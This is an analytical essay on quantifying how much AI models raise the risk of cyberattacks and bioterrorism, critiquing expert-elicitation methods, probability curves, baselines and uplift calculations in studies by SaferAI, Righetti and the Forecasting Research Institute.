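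Besides clearing up misreadings, the discussion is meant to share evidence and make people think harder. Murray and colleagues cite research showing that discussion makes answers more accurate. Their own pilot shows how it can help and how it can cause problems. The baseline for the malware step was 25%. On the easiest task, one expert in the second group first answered 75%, while the other two answered 25% and 25.5%. After five minutes of discussion, the first expert lowered the estimate to 30%. That expert had probably misunderstood the question, since the researchers report that some people read the early questions differently from the rest.

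In the first group, the four initial answers ranged from 27% to 35%, and the revised answers were 28%, 28%, 28% and 29%. The experts may have persuaded each other, but such close agreement after a five-minute conversation, on a question whose answer nobody can check, looks at least partly like conformity. IDEA doesn't require consensus, but it can't prevent experts from drifting towards it.

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which is common in health and environmental research. Like IDEA, it starts with the experts' private judgements, but it aims for agreement. A facilitator leads the experts to a single distribution, which should represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to the discussion. This gives the user one clear result with an agreed justification. For AI risk, IDEA seems the better choice, because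 the experts disagree widely and a negotiated curve would conceal that. AI researchers could still copy SHELF's practice of drawing the curve implied by the experts' answers while the experts are still in the room, so that they can object if it doesn't match what they think.

### Fitting a curve to the answers

To combine the factors, an analyst needs to turn the three values and confidence level into a distribution, which specifies how probable every possible value is. For probabilities, SaferAI uses the *beta distribution*, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and when both parameters are greater than 1, its peak is at $(\alpha-1)/(\alpha+\beta-2)$.

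Suppose an expert's best guess is that attackers with a certain AI model will succeed in running their own code on a victim's machines 70% of the time. Her lowest plausible value is 49%, her highest is 83%, and she is 80% confident that the true rate lies between them. If the analyst splits the remaining 20% evenly between the two ends, a beta distribution with $\alpha = 8$ and $\beta = 4$ fits almost perfectly. It peaks at 70%, with a tenth of the probability below 49% and a tenth above 83%. The mean is 67%, slightly below her best guess, because her range extends further below that guess than above it. Real answers rarely fit this well, since the curve has only two parameters to match three values.

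The number of gangs or the size of a ransom has no natural maximum, so a curve that ends at 1 won't do. For these quantities SaferAI uses the *PERT distribution*, which Charles Clark described in 1962 for estimating how long the activities in a project would take. It is a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum $a$ to a maximum $b$, with its peak at $m$, and it has the mean

$$\mu = \frac{a + 4m + b}{6}$$

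An expert might estimate that a gang makes between $a = 1$ and $b = 20$ attacks a month, most likely $m = 3$. The mean is then $(1 + 12 + 20)/6 = 5.5$, almost twice the best guess, because the true number can be at most 2 below the best guess but up to 17 above it. About three quarters of the probability lies above 3. If $b$ were 5, the range would be symmetrical around 3 and the mean would be 3.

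This matters a great deal once the factors are multiplied. Two independent factors with this distribution have an expected product of about 30, whereas multiplying the best guesses gives 9. Murray and colleagues still ask for the most likely value because research suggests that people tend to report it anyway, and that they report it more accurately than an average. They then calculate the mean from the curve.

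The expert is less than 100% confident in the lowest and highest plausible values, so part of the curve has to lie beyond them. They therefore can't serve as $a$ and $b$ in the formula, and a computer searches for the $a$ and $b$ that fit best. If the expert in the example is only 80% sure that the true number is between 1 and 20, a tenth of the probability should be below 1 and a tenth above 20. With $a$ at zero, putting a tenth above 20 requires a $b$ of about 46, which raises the mean from 5.5 to nearly 10. The fit is still a compromise, because no PERT curve that starts at zero or above and peaks at 3 can put a tenth of its probability below 1.

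The expected value depends heavily on the far end of the curve, which the expert never described, so a different family of curves would give a different mean for the same answers. A lognormal distribution, which analysts often use for costs, has no upper limit. Murray and colleagues mention it as an option but keep to one family for simplicity. They also warn that their method probably underestimates the risk where rare, very large losses make up much of the total, and recommend modelling such losses separately.

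### Faults in the answers and what reduces them

A supplied baseline helps experts who have little data, but it can act as an *anchor*, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. Answers such as 25.5% in the pilot look like small adjustments to the 25% the researchers provided. These answers may be sensible for an easy task, but nobody knows what the same experts would have said without the baseline.

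SaferAI has tested whether experts accept whatever probabilities they are shown, though with only one reviewer. Murray and colleagues gave him twelve baseline probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them, and warned him that some values might be false. He objected to all three. When they cut the chance of collecting the victim's data from 90% to 25%, he replied that this step would hardly hold attackers back. When they raised the chance of running code from 50% to 85%, he called the figure "a little high" and suggested 60%. The researchers conclude that the review works as planned. But 60% is still above the original 50%, and "a little high" is a mild response to an error of 35 points, so the false number may have influenced him even though he noticed it was too high.

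Murray and colleagues suggest having several experts each build a baseline and then agree on one, which would be expensive. A cheaper check would be to withhold the baseline from half the panel until after the first round. Some experts make the opposite mistake and overlook the baseline, as one member of the ransomware panel apparently did when giving an estimate a third its size. A simple automatic warning would catch such cases.

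Several participants in the pilot noticed that they were inclined to raise their estimate with every question because the tasks came in order of difficulty. The ransomware panel saw all the task descriptions at once, and Murray and colleagues suspect that this also encouraged steadily rising answers. Estimates should never fall from one level to the next, since an AI model at a higher level can do everything the one below can. But an expert might add five points each time simply because the next task is harder. To measure the effect of order, half the panel could start with the hardest task and work down, and their answers for each level could be compared with the other half's.

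Fatigue is hard to avoid with 50 sets of questions. It helps to let experts work alone over several weeks and to leave out steps that attackers nearly always complete. One expert gave the same estimate at all five levels for one factor, which could be a considered view or a sign of tiredness, and a reader can distinguish the two only from the written reasons. SaferAI keeps the same experts for the whole scenario because estimating one factor helps with the others, although dividing the factors among them would reduce each expert's work.

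Private estimates, a moderator and small groups all limit the influence of confident speakers. Group size matters because people in groups of more than five tend not to make full use of everyone's opinion. The pilot therefore split its participants into two groups and separated colleagues from the same organisation. The groups settled on different arguments and numbers, which suggests that an expert's final answer depends partly on who else is in the discussion. Running more than one group at least makes this effect visible.

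Changing how the questions are asked cannot correct for who took part, because the nine experts' answers don't show what the other 34 would have said. People who give up weeks for a study of AI risk may be more worried about AI than their colleagues, or more impressed by it. The field is also small, and Pierre-François Gimenez, who co-wrote the pilot, is among its listed participants. Researchers could put one or two of the questions to everyone who declines to take part, which would take a few minutes and give some idea of how unusual the panel is.

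The shortage of people who understand both AI and the type of harm is harder to fix, and Murray and colleagues expect it to be worse in biology than in cybersecurity. Even security specialists can struggle with the test material. One participant in the pilot, who didn't understand every stage of the fourth task, wrote that it "pattern-matches as very impressive" and put the chance of success at 60%. A superforecaster can ask such a participant for better reasons but can't supply the missing knowledge.

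SaferAI cites nuclear safety as a precedent for relying on experts, and the nuclear industry has dealt with small panels partly by changing what it asks experts to do. Guidelines written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and others in 1997, originally for earthquake hazards, distinguish people who argue for a theory from people who evaluate all the theories. The evaluators must represent the range of views that the informed technical community would hold, not just their own, and independent reviewers monitor the process. An AI panel could borrow this by asking each expert to also estimate what other specialists would say. Copying the whole procedure would be much harder because its most demanding versions can take years for a single site, and several generations of AI models would appear in that time.

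## Estimating how much AI adds to the risk

Uplift compares an estimate for the world with AI to one for a baseline. The analyst has to choose the baseline, whether to subtract or divide, and whether to compare the estimates expert by expert or after merging the panel's answers. These choices can change the result severalfold, even if the experts' answers stay the same.

### Subtracting or dividing

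Suppose AI raises the yearly chance of one attack from 1 in a million to 20 in a million, and that of another from 10% to 15%. The first chance grows twentyfold and the second by half, but AI adds 19 in a million to the first and 50,000 in a million to the second. If both attacks do the same damage, almost all the extra harm comes from the second.

The difference is the better figure for expected harm, because multiplying it by the harm per event gives the harm that AI adds. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti calculates that an extra half a percentage point in the yearly chance of an outbreak that kills 300,000 people means 1,500 more expected deaths a year. The ratio is easier to apply elsewhere, such as to a country with a different rate of attacks, but it becomes unreliable when the baseline is tiny and therefore hard to estimate. If the baseline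 in the first example is really 10 in a million rather than 1, the ratio falls from 20 to 2, while the difference only falls from 19 to 10 in a million. Publishing the baseline next to the uplift lets readers work out both figures.

### The choice of baseline

SaferAI compares its results with a world in which attackers have no AI that could solve even the easiest of its benchmark tasks. Murray and colleagues justify this baseline by noting that most of their baseline statistics are a few years old, and that GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024. But that is five of the 40 tasks, so some criminals may already have had a little help from AI when those statistics were collected. If so, the baseline is slightly too high and the estimated uplift slightly too low.

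*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) lists other possible baselines: human performance, the AI models available at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and competitors' current models. Analysts call the increase over any of these baselines *marginal risk*, as opposed to the absolute level of risk. Suppose the yearly chance of some attack is 1% without AI, 5% with the models already on the market, and 5.5% once a new model is released. The risk is then 5.5 times the no-AI baseline and 10% above the market baseline. The 10% figure leaves out the earlier rise from 1% to 5%, and the comparison with no AI doesn't show how little of the total increase comes from the new model.

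At least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred to competitors' models in some form, according to Williams and colleagues. Anthropic's May 2025 policy, since rewritten, let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and lobby the US government for regulation. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had a similar clause, but required the company to confirm the competitor's conduct rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind allowed weaker security for a model no more capable than public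 models with weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon considered what existing tools offered. Meta applied its critical threshold only if a threat scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two companies release equally dangerous models, neither model reaches the threshold.

There is a reasonable case for these clauses, since safeguards take time and money and may achieve little if a terrorist can get the same help from another company. But Williams and colleagues show that this reasoning holds only if the terrorist knows about the less protected model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both. Accidents are different, because harmful health advice, for instance, reaches more people when a second company relaxes its safeguards. A company also needs to know what its competitor's model can do and how well that model's safeguards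 work. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it was still determining whether its own model had passed the relevant threshold, so it would presumably be even less certain about a competitor's.

Even if every company judges its own contribution correctly, the contributions can add up to an unacceptable total. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each raises the risk by 20% over what is already available. No single release looks alarming, but the risk ends up about six times as high. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also compare it to the case of a worker who became ill after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all the owners liable. Comparing new models with competitors'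 models helps show what one more release would change, but somebody also has to track the total against a fixed baseline, such as the models of 2023.

### Righetti's model of bioterrorism

Righetti considers only the risk that an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately causes an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He chose such small groups partly because few of them could succeed today, so AI could make more difference to them than to people who would have succeeded anyway.

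The model multiplies six inputs: the number of people with the necessary money and education, the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory, the share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. The first four inputs differ between people with a biology PhD and laboratory experience, graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else.

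| Input | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

The arrows show what changes when AI passes two thresholds. First, a randomised trial finds that AI raises the share of STEM graduates who can make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months by ten percentage points. Second, AI helps such graduates write an attack plan that judges from the national security community rate as satisfactory. The remaining inputs stay the same in both cases: a 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and 2.5 million deaths if it does. (Righetti's summary table labels the third row as the share who would be stopped,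 but his calculation only works if it is the share who get through.)

Few of these numbers can be estimated from direct data, so Righetti uses *reference classes*, groups of similar past events. To estimate how many people would get past the practical obstacles, he considers terrorists who tried to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (about a fifth of the individuals seeking biological agents succeeded), high-value heists (18 of 23 succeeded), and plots against American presidents (2 of 32 injured or killed the target). He treats the heists as an upper bound and the plots as a lower one. He bases his estimate of laboratory success on earlier expert estimates and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which he checks against error rates in fields such as surgery. The chance of success also depends on how long would-be attackers keep trying, and his reference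 classes for this include diets and gym memberships. He bases his estimate of deaths on the record of natural pandemics, and a small chance of more than 100 million deaths accounts for much of the average.

The hardest input to estimate is how many people would attempt a biological attack. Past cases of people seeking biological weapons suggest about 0.01 per million a year among STEM graduates, and the rate of assassination attempts on American presidents suggests about 0.1. Righetti uses a higher rate, 0.3, for biology PhDs because people who know the field are more likely to think of such an attack and to expect it to work. That rate is plausible, but the baseline depends heavily on it. Multiplying the central values gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of about 0.16%, close to the 0.15% from his simulation. Biology PhDs account for about three quarters of that 0.16%.

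With AI past both thresholds, the same multiplication gives 1.1%, and Righetti's simulation gives 1.05%, which he rounds to 1.0% in the abstract. STEM graduates then account for 60% of the risk and biology PhDs for about a fifth. If biology PhDs were only as willing as other STEM graduates are without AI, at 0.03 per million, the baseline would fall to 0.05% and the figure with AI to 0.9%. The ratio of the risk with AI to the baseline would rise from 7 to 17, but the difference between them would fall only from 1.0 to 0.9 percentage points.

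The trial that defines the first threshold would measure only one of the changes in the table. Raising laboratory success among STEM graduates from 1% to 11% and changing nothing else brings the yearly risk to about 0.5%. Righetti reaches 1% by also assuming that AI helps the other two groups in the laboratory, and that twice as many people without biology PhDs will try once they hear that success has become easier. These are sensible guesses, but they contribute more than half of the increase, and a laboratory trial couldn't confirm them. The second threshold changes none of the numbers, because Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning roughly offsets the lower ability of the people who can now make a virus.

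His 90% intervals are wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. Both calculations use the same uncertain inputs, such as the chance that a virus spreads, so when one result is high the other tends to be high too. The overlap between the intervals therefore doesn't mean that AI may add nothing.

Righetti reports a rise from 2,000 to 14,000 expected deaths a year and values the increase of 12,000 at about $100 billion. Dividing 12,000 deaths by the 0.85-percentage-point rise in probability gives about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, but his input is 2.5 million. The figures probably differ because he describes the 2,000 as the median of his simulation, while expected deaths are a mean, which lies well above the median in a distribution with a long upper tail. If the simulated results are roughly lognormal, his intervals imply means near 8,000 and 58,000, and AI would add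 about 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model after reading a draft of Righetti's reasoning. Their combined median estimates were somewhat lower than Righetti's, with the probability rising from 0.1% to 0.6% a year and deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. The web page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also gives 0.1% and 0.6%, but as Righetti's own conclusion, with about 10,000 expected deaths. Citations of the study need to identify which version the figures come from.

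All these results assume that nobody has added safeguards. Righetti estimates that if AI or other technology also helped attackers find a more dangerous virus, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only a little further, to 1.3%. He estimates that deaths would rise to 52,000, mainly because he assumes an epidemic would kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

### Comparing each expert with themselves

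When several people estimate both risks, the order of the calculation matters. Take three invented experts:

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.1% | 2.0% | 20 | 1.9 |
| Expert B | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Expert C | 1.0% | 1.5% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Median of the column | 0.3% | 1.5% | 1.7 | 0.5 |

None of the three experts thinks that AI multiplies the risk by five, even though the median rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, a difference of 1.2 percentage points. The 0.3% is B's answer and the 1.5% is C's. A thinks that AI raises the risk twentyfold, B thinks it raises it by two thirds, and C thinks it raises it by half. The medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic survey were also 0.3% and 1.5%, and those two figures alone don't show how much uplift a typical participant expected.

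Among Righetti's six expert reviewers, the median yearly chance of an epidemic tripled from 0.2% to 0.6% with AI, but the median for deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. Dividing deaths by the chance of an epidemic suggests that AI would halve the number of deaths per epidemic, which nothing in the scenario would explain. The mismatch seems to arise because each median can come from a different reviewer.

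Using averages solves part of the problem, because the difference between two averages always equals the average of the individual differences (0.87 points in the example). This doesn't hold for ratios. With geometric means, the ratio is the same whether the answers are pooled before or after calculating it (3.7 in the example), but the difference isn't. The safest procedure is to calculate each expert's uplift first and then pool the results. Studies that report medians should also include each expert's pair of answers, anonymized if necessary, so that others can do this calculation.

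SaferAI avoids the problem by giving every expert the same baseline, but an expert who disagrees with that baseline can distort the estimate of uplift. Suppose the baseline chance of success at some step without AI is 30%, but an expert thinks it is 40% and expects AI to add five percentage points. If she answers 45%, the analyst will record an uplift of 15 points, ten of which come from her disagreement with the baseline. Asking for her own baseline as well would separate that disagreement from the uplift she expects.

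### When a narrower range looks like a lower risk

A second error can occur within a single expert's answers. Suppose the earlier estimate of 1 to 20 attacks a month, most likely 3 (a PERT mean of 5.5), describes a gang without AI. The expert then estimates that with AI the gang will make 2 to 8, most likely 4. The best guess has risen by a third and the minimum has doubled, but the mean has fallen to 4.3 because the maximum has dropped from 20 to 8. Since the model uses the means, AI will appear to make the gang less active. If the mean falls by the same proportion for three factors, expected damage falls by about half.

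In two of SaferAI's nine models (espionage and ransomware against large firms), the estimated risk with the AI of late 2025 was below the baseline. Murray and colleagues think two causes combined to produce this result. The language models that stood in for experts produced arguments that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. They also often produced much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline's, although they were given the baseline's ranges. In the espionage model, all four main factors fell. Individual factors also fell in three other models (data breach, access broking and denial of service), but increases elsewhere outweighed them. The same error may therefore have lowered the estimated uplift in models that still show an increase.

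A simple check would catch many of these cases. If AI can only help attackers, every percentile of the estimate with AI should be at least as high as the same percentile of the baseline. An expert who can rule out more than 8 attacks a month with AI should be able to rule them out without it too. If she thinks AI can also hinder attackers, she can say so, and the lower mean is then her real opinion. Another solution is to ask experts directly how much AI changes the number of attacks. An expert who thinks AI increases attacks by a third can apply that increase to her whole baseline range, which raises the mean from 5.5 to 7.3.

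### What the nine cyber models found

Murray and colleagues calculated each risk model at three levels: the baseline, the best AI of October 2025, and "saturation", where AI can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. For Cybench, the second level is the 55% of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved. For eight of the nine risk models, all the estimates with AI came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulating five different experts, and one human specialist reviewed the values. The human panel on ransomware against small firms expected a much larger uplift than the simulated experts did.

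Of the seven models in which the AI of late 2025 raised the risk, the one for phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase. The simulated experts mentioned personalised emails and research on victims, which AI can already do well. At saturation, total risk was again significantly higher than with the AI of late 2025. For attacks on large infrastructure, the simulated experts wrote that current AI could not help much with sophisticated exploits, but that a system able to solve the whole benchmark probably could. The results show no clear link between how skilled the attackers are and how much AI helps them.

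Murray and colleagues use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, to compare how much each factor contributes to the increase in risk. If AI doubles the number of attackers and raises their success rate by half, the risk triples, and the growth in attackers accounts for 63% of the increase on the logarithmic scale ($\ln 2 / \ln 3$). None of the four main factors dominates across the nine models. The number of attempts per attacker is never the largest contributor, partly because more attempts attract more police attention and need more infrastructure. With the AI of late 2025, the chance of success rose in all the models except data breach and espionage. The number of attacks grew most for phishing and data breaches.

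In the models, more ransomware gangs attack small firms as AI improves, but the number attacking large firms hardly changes. This gives little support to the idea that AI will let gangs move on to bigger victims. The results for infrastructure are mixed. More attackers target large facilities, especially at saturation, but successful attacks on them grow less than successful attacks on small ones.

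Murray and colleagues call these results illustrative, warn readers not to treat them as forecasts, and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. But they think the results can help with relative and directional questions, such as which defences to improve first. The results may not yet be reliable enough for that. In two models AI appeared to lower the risk, possibly because of the shape of a range, and the ranking of the other models depends on simulated experts whose errors may differ between scenarios. The explanations of where attackers get stuck are probably more useful than the ranking.

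### Risk if models reach a score, and risk because they do

An expert who is asked "How likely is an attack next year if AI models reach this score?" can correctly give a higher probability than if they don't reach it, even if AI adds nothing to the risk. Suppose technology in general is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. The yearly chance of an engineered epidemic is 1% if it advances quickly and 0.2% if it advances slowly, regardless of AI, because laboratory equipment improves too. AI reaches the score with 80% probability in the fast case and 20% in the slow one. If AI reaches the score, technology is probably advancing quickly, and the chance of an epidemic is 0.84%. If it doesn't, the chance is 0.36%. The risk is more than twice as high when AI reaches the score, even though the example assumes that AI causes none of the increase.

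The 0.84% figure is right for deciding when to prepare for an epidemic, but not for estimating how much safeguards on AI models would reduce the risk, since in this example they would not reduce it at all. Estimating the effect of safeguards requires a causal estimate, for which the expert has to imagine the same year and the same state of technology both with and without the AI models available to attackers.

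Righetti's first threshold comes close to measuring what AI adds, because a randomised trial compares similar people with and without AI. But his scenario for discovering new viruses also allows for help from "other technology", so not all of its extra deaths are due to AI. Murray and colleagues also ask about AI's causal effect, in their case on attackers who use a model with a given score. But the score is only an indirect measure of what the model can do. A company could train a model to solve the tasks used for scoring without making it much more useful to criminals, and the risk estimate would still rise.

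SaferAI's models hold defences constant because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. To drop the assumption that attackers have full access to the AI, Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards. Only the uplift, meaning the damage AI adds, should be multiplied. If expected damage is $20 million a year without AI and $80 million with it, the uplift is $60 million. If a quarter of attackers get access, expected damage is $20 million plus a quarter of $60 million, or $35 million. Multiplying the whole $80 million by a quarter would give $20 million, the same as without AI, and wrongly imply that AI adds no risk.

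## How far experts disagree, and why

The same median estimate can come from a panel whose members nearly agree or from one whose members differ by a factor of a hundred. Hardly anyone can yet check the estimates in AI risk models against events, so readers have to judge how far to trust a figure partly by how much the experts disagreed and what they disagreed about.

### Two groups in the malware pilot

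SaferAI's 2025 pilot allows the closest look at a disagreement, because the researchers published the participants' answers from before and after discussion. Participants estimated how likely a criminal group was to succeed with its malware in an attack on a large American company, starting from the supplied figure of 25% without AI. After Murray and colleagues had discarded the answers of the two people who misread the question, five people remained for the last three tasks, and seven for the first two, which two participants answered before leaving early. Their final estimates were:

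| Hardest task the AI can solve | Time of fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28%, 28%, 28%, 29% | 25.5%, 25.5%, 30% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 35%, 41%, 45%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 32%, 40%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 55%, 60%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

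The two group averages were about one percentage point apart on the easiest task and 34 points apart on the hardest, which involves getting past a website's firewall. Group A thought an AI model at this level would almost triple the gang's chance of success, while group B thought it would raise the chance by about half. The pilot's headline range for a model that can solve the whole benchmark is 40% to 65%, but all five answers on the hardest task fall outside that range.

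Members of group A argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so an AI model that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. They also thought the hardest tasks came close to real malware development. Group B objected that each task is a self-contained puzzle, whereas someone writing real malware has to handle many connected problems at once. They also thought that few people are skilled at getting good work out of a language model.

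These arguments don't directly contradict each other. Gangs may well lack skill, and puzzles may still be a poor test of whether AI can supply it. The experts disagree mainly about how well success at puzzles carries over to real attacks, and even those who found a task equally impressive disagreed about this. One member of group A had seen capable attackers go to great lengths to avoid firewalls like the one in the last task, and answered 75%. A member of group B admitted they could not solve the fourth task within four hours but still gave only 35% at first, because "building LLM tools is still hard".

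Discussion narrowed the differences within each group but not between the groups. On the fourth task, group A's answers went from 40%, 55% and 60% to 55%, 60% and 60%, and group B's went from 32% and 35% to 33% and 33%. The gap between the group averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. The two groups never discussed the tasks with each other, so neither had to answer the other's main argument. On the last task, a member of group B wrote that the discussion was a reason to think less about whether a challenge was hard and more about whether it resembled a real network. Discussion had therefore changed how this person made estimates, which is likely to affect every later answer.

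Some of the gap may predate the discussions. Before the first one, everyone in group A gave a higher estimate than two of the three people in group B. Seven people are too few to tell whether the groups differed because of their members or their discussions. Researchers could test this with little extra work by showing each group a written summary of the other group's reasons and then asking for a third estimate.

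Ambiguous wording added to the spread, especially on the early tasks. Participants made different assumptions about whether the AI model could solve a task reliably or had solved it only once, and about whether it needed one attempt or several. Two members of group A gave lower final estimates for the third task than for the second, even though an AI model that can solve the third should also be able to solve the second. One of them found the third task tedious rather than creative, and seems to have rated how useful that task was instead of the general capability of a model that could solve it. The question also asked about "creating malware", while the step in the risk model included deploying it. One participant counted help with spreading the malware through the company's network, which belongs to the next step.

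Clearer wording might also have narrowed the gap between the groups. Group B's point about the skill needed to use a language model depends on how skilled the gang is, which the researchers didn't specify. But group B's other argument, that puzzles are unlike real work, would apply however precisely the gang was described. Murray and colleagues conclude that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may come from not knowing which measurements matter in the real world, and that building more puzzles of the same kind won't reduce it.

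### Ransom sizes and gang numbers

The ransomware panel had a much more detailed scenario and far more time, but its nine experts still disagreed widely. Murray and colleagues found that the experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs or the damage per attack, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. As the benchmark tasks got harder, the quantity estimates spread further apart, while the spread of the probability estimates stayed about the same.

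Experts can differ more about the number of attackers than about their success rate, partly because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. If attackers without AI break in 60% of the time, even perfect AI can raise that rate only by a factor of 1.67, whereas the scenario's 200 gangs could become 250 or 2,000. If two experts put one step's probability of success at 80% and 95% but agree about everything else, their estimates of yearly damage will differ by less than a fifth. If they agree about every step but expect 250 and 1,000 gangs, their estimates will differ fourfold.

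The experts also had less to go on when they estimated quantities. Security specialists deal with whether attack techniques work as part of their jobs, but the number of gangs depends on criminals' decisions. Some panel members argued that AI can't remove the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation, which is getting the operators to accept you. The LockBit gang, for example, asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that newcomers could work alone with old, publicly available ransomware code, particularly in countries with weak law enforcement. But some pointed out that an unknown gang has trouble making a credible threat. The number of gangs attacking small firms could also grow if existing gangs changed their targets.

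Experts disagreed similarly about the number of attacks per gang. AI could automate the most time-consuming work, such as finding flaws and writing the code to exploit them. But a gang that can launch many more attacks may decide not to, because that would attract attention. A coding benchmark provides almost no evidence about such decisions, even if it measures the AI model's abilities well.

Two of the probabilities also produced a wide range of answers. One was the chance of gaining higher privileges once inside the network. Sceptics thought this depends mainly on how the victim has set up its security, so that AI would make a difference only if it could find previously unknown flaws. Others replied that most small firms are badly set up anyway, and that AI would help attackers find their way around and finish before anyone noticed them. (Some doubted that speed matters much against automated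 defences.)

The other was the chance of moving from one machine to the next. An attacker can do this by exploiting a software flaw or by deceiving an employee, and AI models might help with deception while still fairly weak, long before they could help with flaws. An expert who thinks mainly of deception will expect uplift at an earlier level than one who thinks of flaws. Experts give a single probability covering both routes, so their answers don't show which route they had in mind.

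Experts can also agree about how much AI helps each kind of gang and still disagree about how much it raises the overall success rate, because that depends on each kind's share of attacks. Several thought AI would help the weaker gangs most. One participant noted that the eight largest sellers of stolen network access account for 80% of all offers, and thought ransomware attacks are probably just as concentrated. If so, even a large improvement among weak gangs would raise the overall success rate only a little.

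### Do experts know when they are outliers?

One might expect an expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's to give a wide range, since equally qualified people have looked at the same material and reached other conclusions. Murray and colleagues tested this on the ransomware panel. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation, across answers, between the width of the expert's range and the distance of the best guess from the group average. A value of 1 means that an expert's ranges are always wider where the best guess is further from the average, and a value of 0 means no such tendency.

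The correlation between the width of an expert's range and the distance of their best guess from the group's ran from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with an average of 0.38. For the expert at 0.08, the two were almost unrelated, so that expert may have been overconfident in some estimates and too cautious in others.

A low correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the group average doesn't prove that the expert is at fault. An expert who knows something the others don't has good reason to give a narrow range far from the average, and the whole group could be wrong. The high correlations may also be less impressive than they look. Murray and colleagues describe both width and distance as plain differences. If they didn't rescale them, answers in dollars would have wide ranges and large distances while probabilities would have small ones, so the correlation would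 be positive even for an expert who ignored the other experts. Calculating the correlation separately for each factor would avoid this problem.

The experts' own ranges don't reliably reflect the disagreement between them, so a risk model needs to represent both. SaferAI does this by running its simulation with one expert's answers at a time and then combining the results. For the ransomware panel, at least three quarters of the combined outcomes are below the average. One or two experts with very high estimates could produce this pattern, since each of the nine supplies a ninth of the outcomes. Long upper tails in everyone's answers could also produce it, and readers would need each expert's results separately to tell which explanation is right.

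### Forecasts of an epidemic

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters directly for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, rather than for estimates of each step of an attack. It then asked how their answers would change in thirteen scenarios where AI models achieved various results by early 2026. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% in the scenario where AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The superforecasters gave similar estimates.

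The institute's summary shows each median with a 95% confidence interval. This interval shows how precisely a sample of this size determines the median, not how widely the experts' opinions range. With 46 answers, it covers roughly the middle third. If 15 experts had said 0.01%, another 15 had said 10%, and the rest about 0.3%, the median would be about 0.3% with a narrow interval, even though the highest estimates would be a thousand times the lowest.

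The experts' backgrounds gave them reasons to differ. Of the 46, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% only in biosecurity, and 17% only in laboratory biology. Someone who grows viruses professionally knows how often the work fails for reasons that manuals don't mention, while a biosecurity researcher is more likely to know about past attempts to acquire biological weapons. Comparing the subgroups' medians would show whether background affected the estimates, although only about eight experts had a purely laboratory background.

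Participants also estimated the effect of safeguards. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly chance of an epidemic at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required companies selling synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Going by the medians, these measures would remove about nine tenths of the increase in risk from AI. This may be more useful for policy than the level of risk itself, because two experts who put the danger at 0.5% and 5% can both support DNA screening if they agree that it removes most of the risk AI adds. But the medians don't show how many experts agree on that.

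### Broader questions and larger panels

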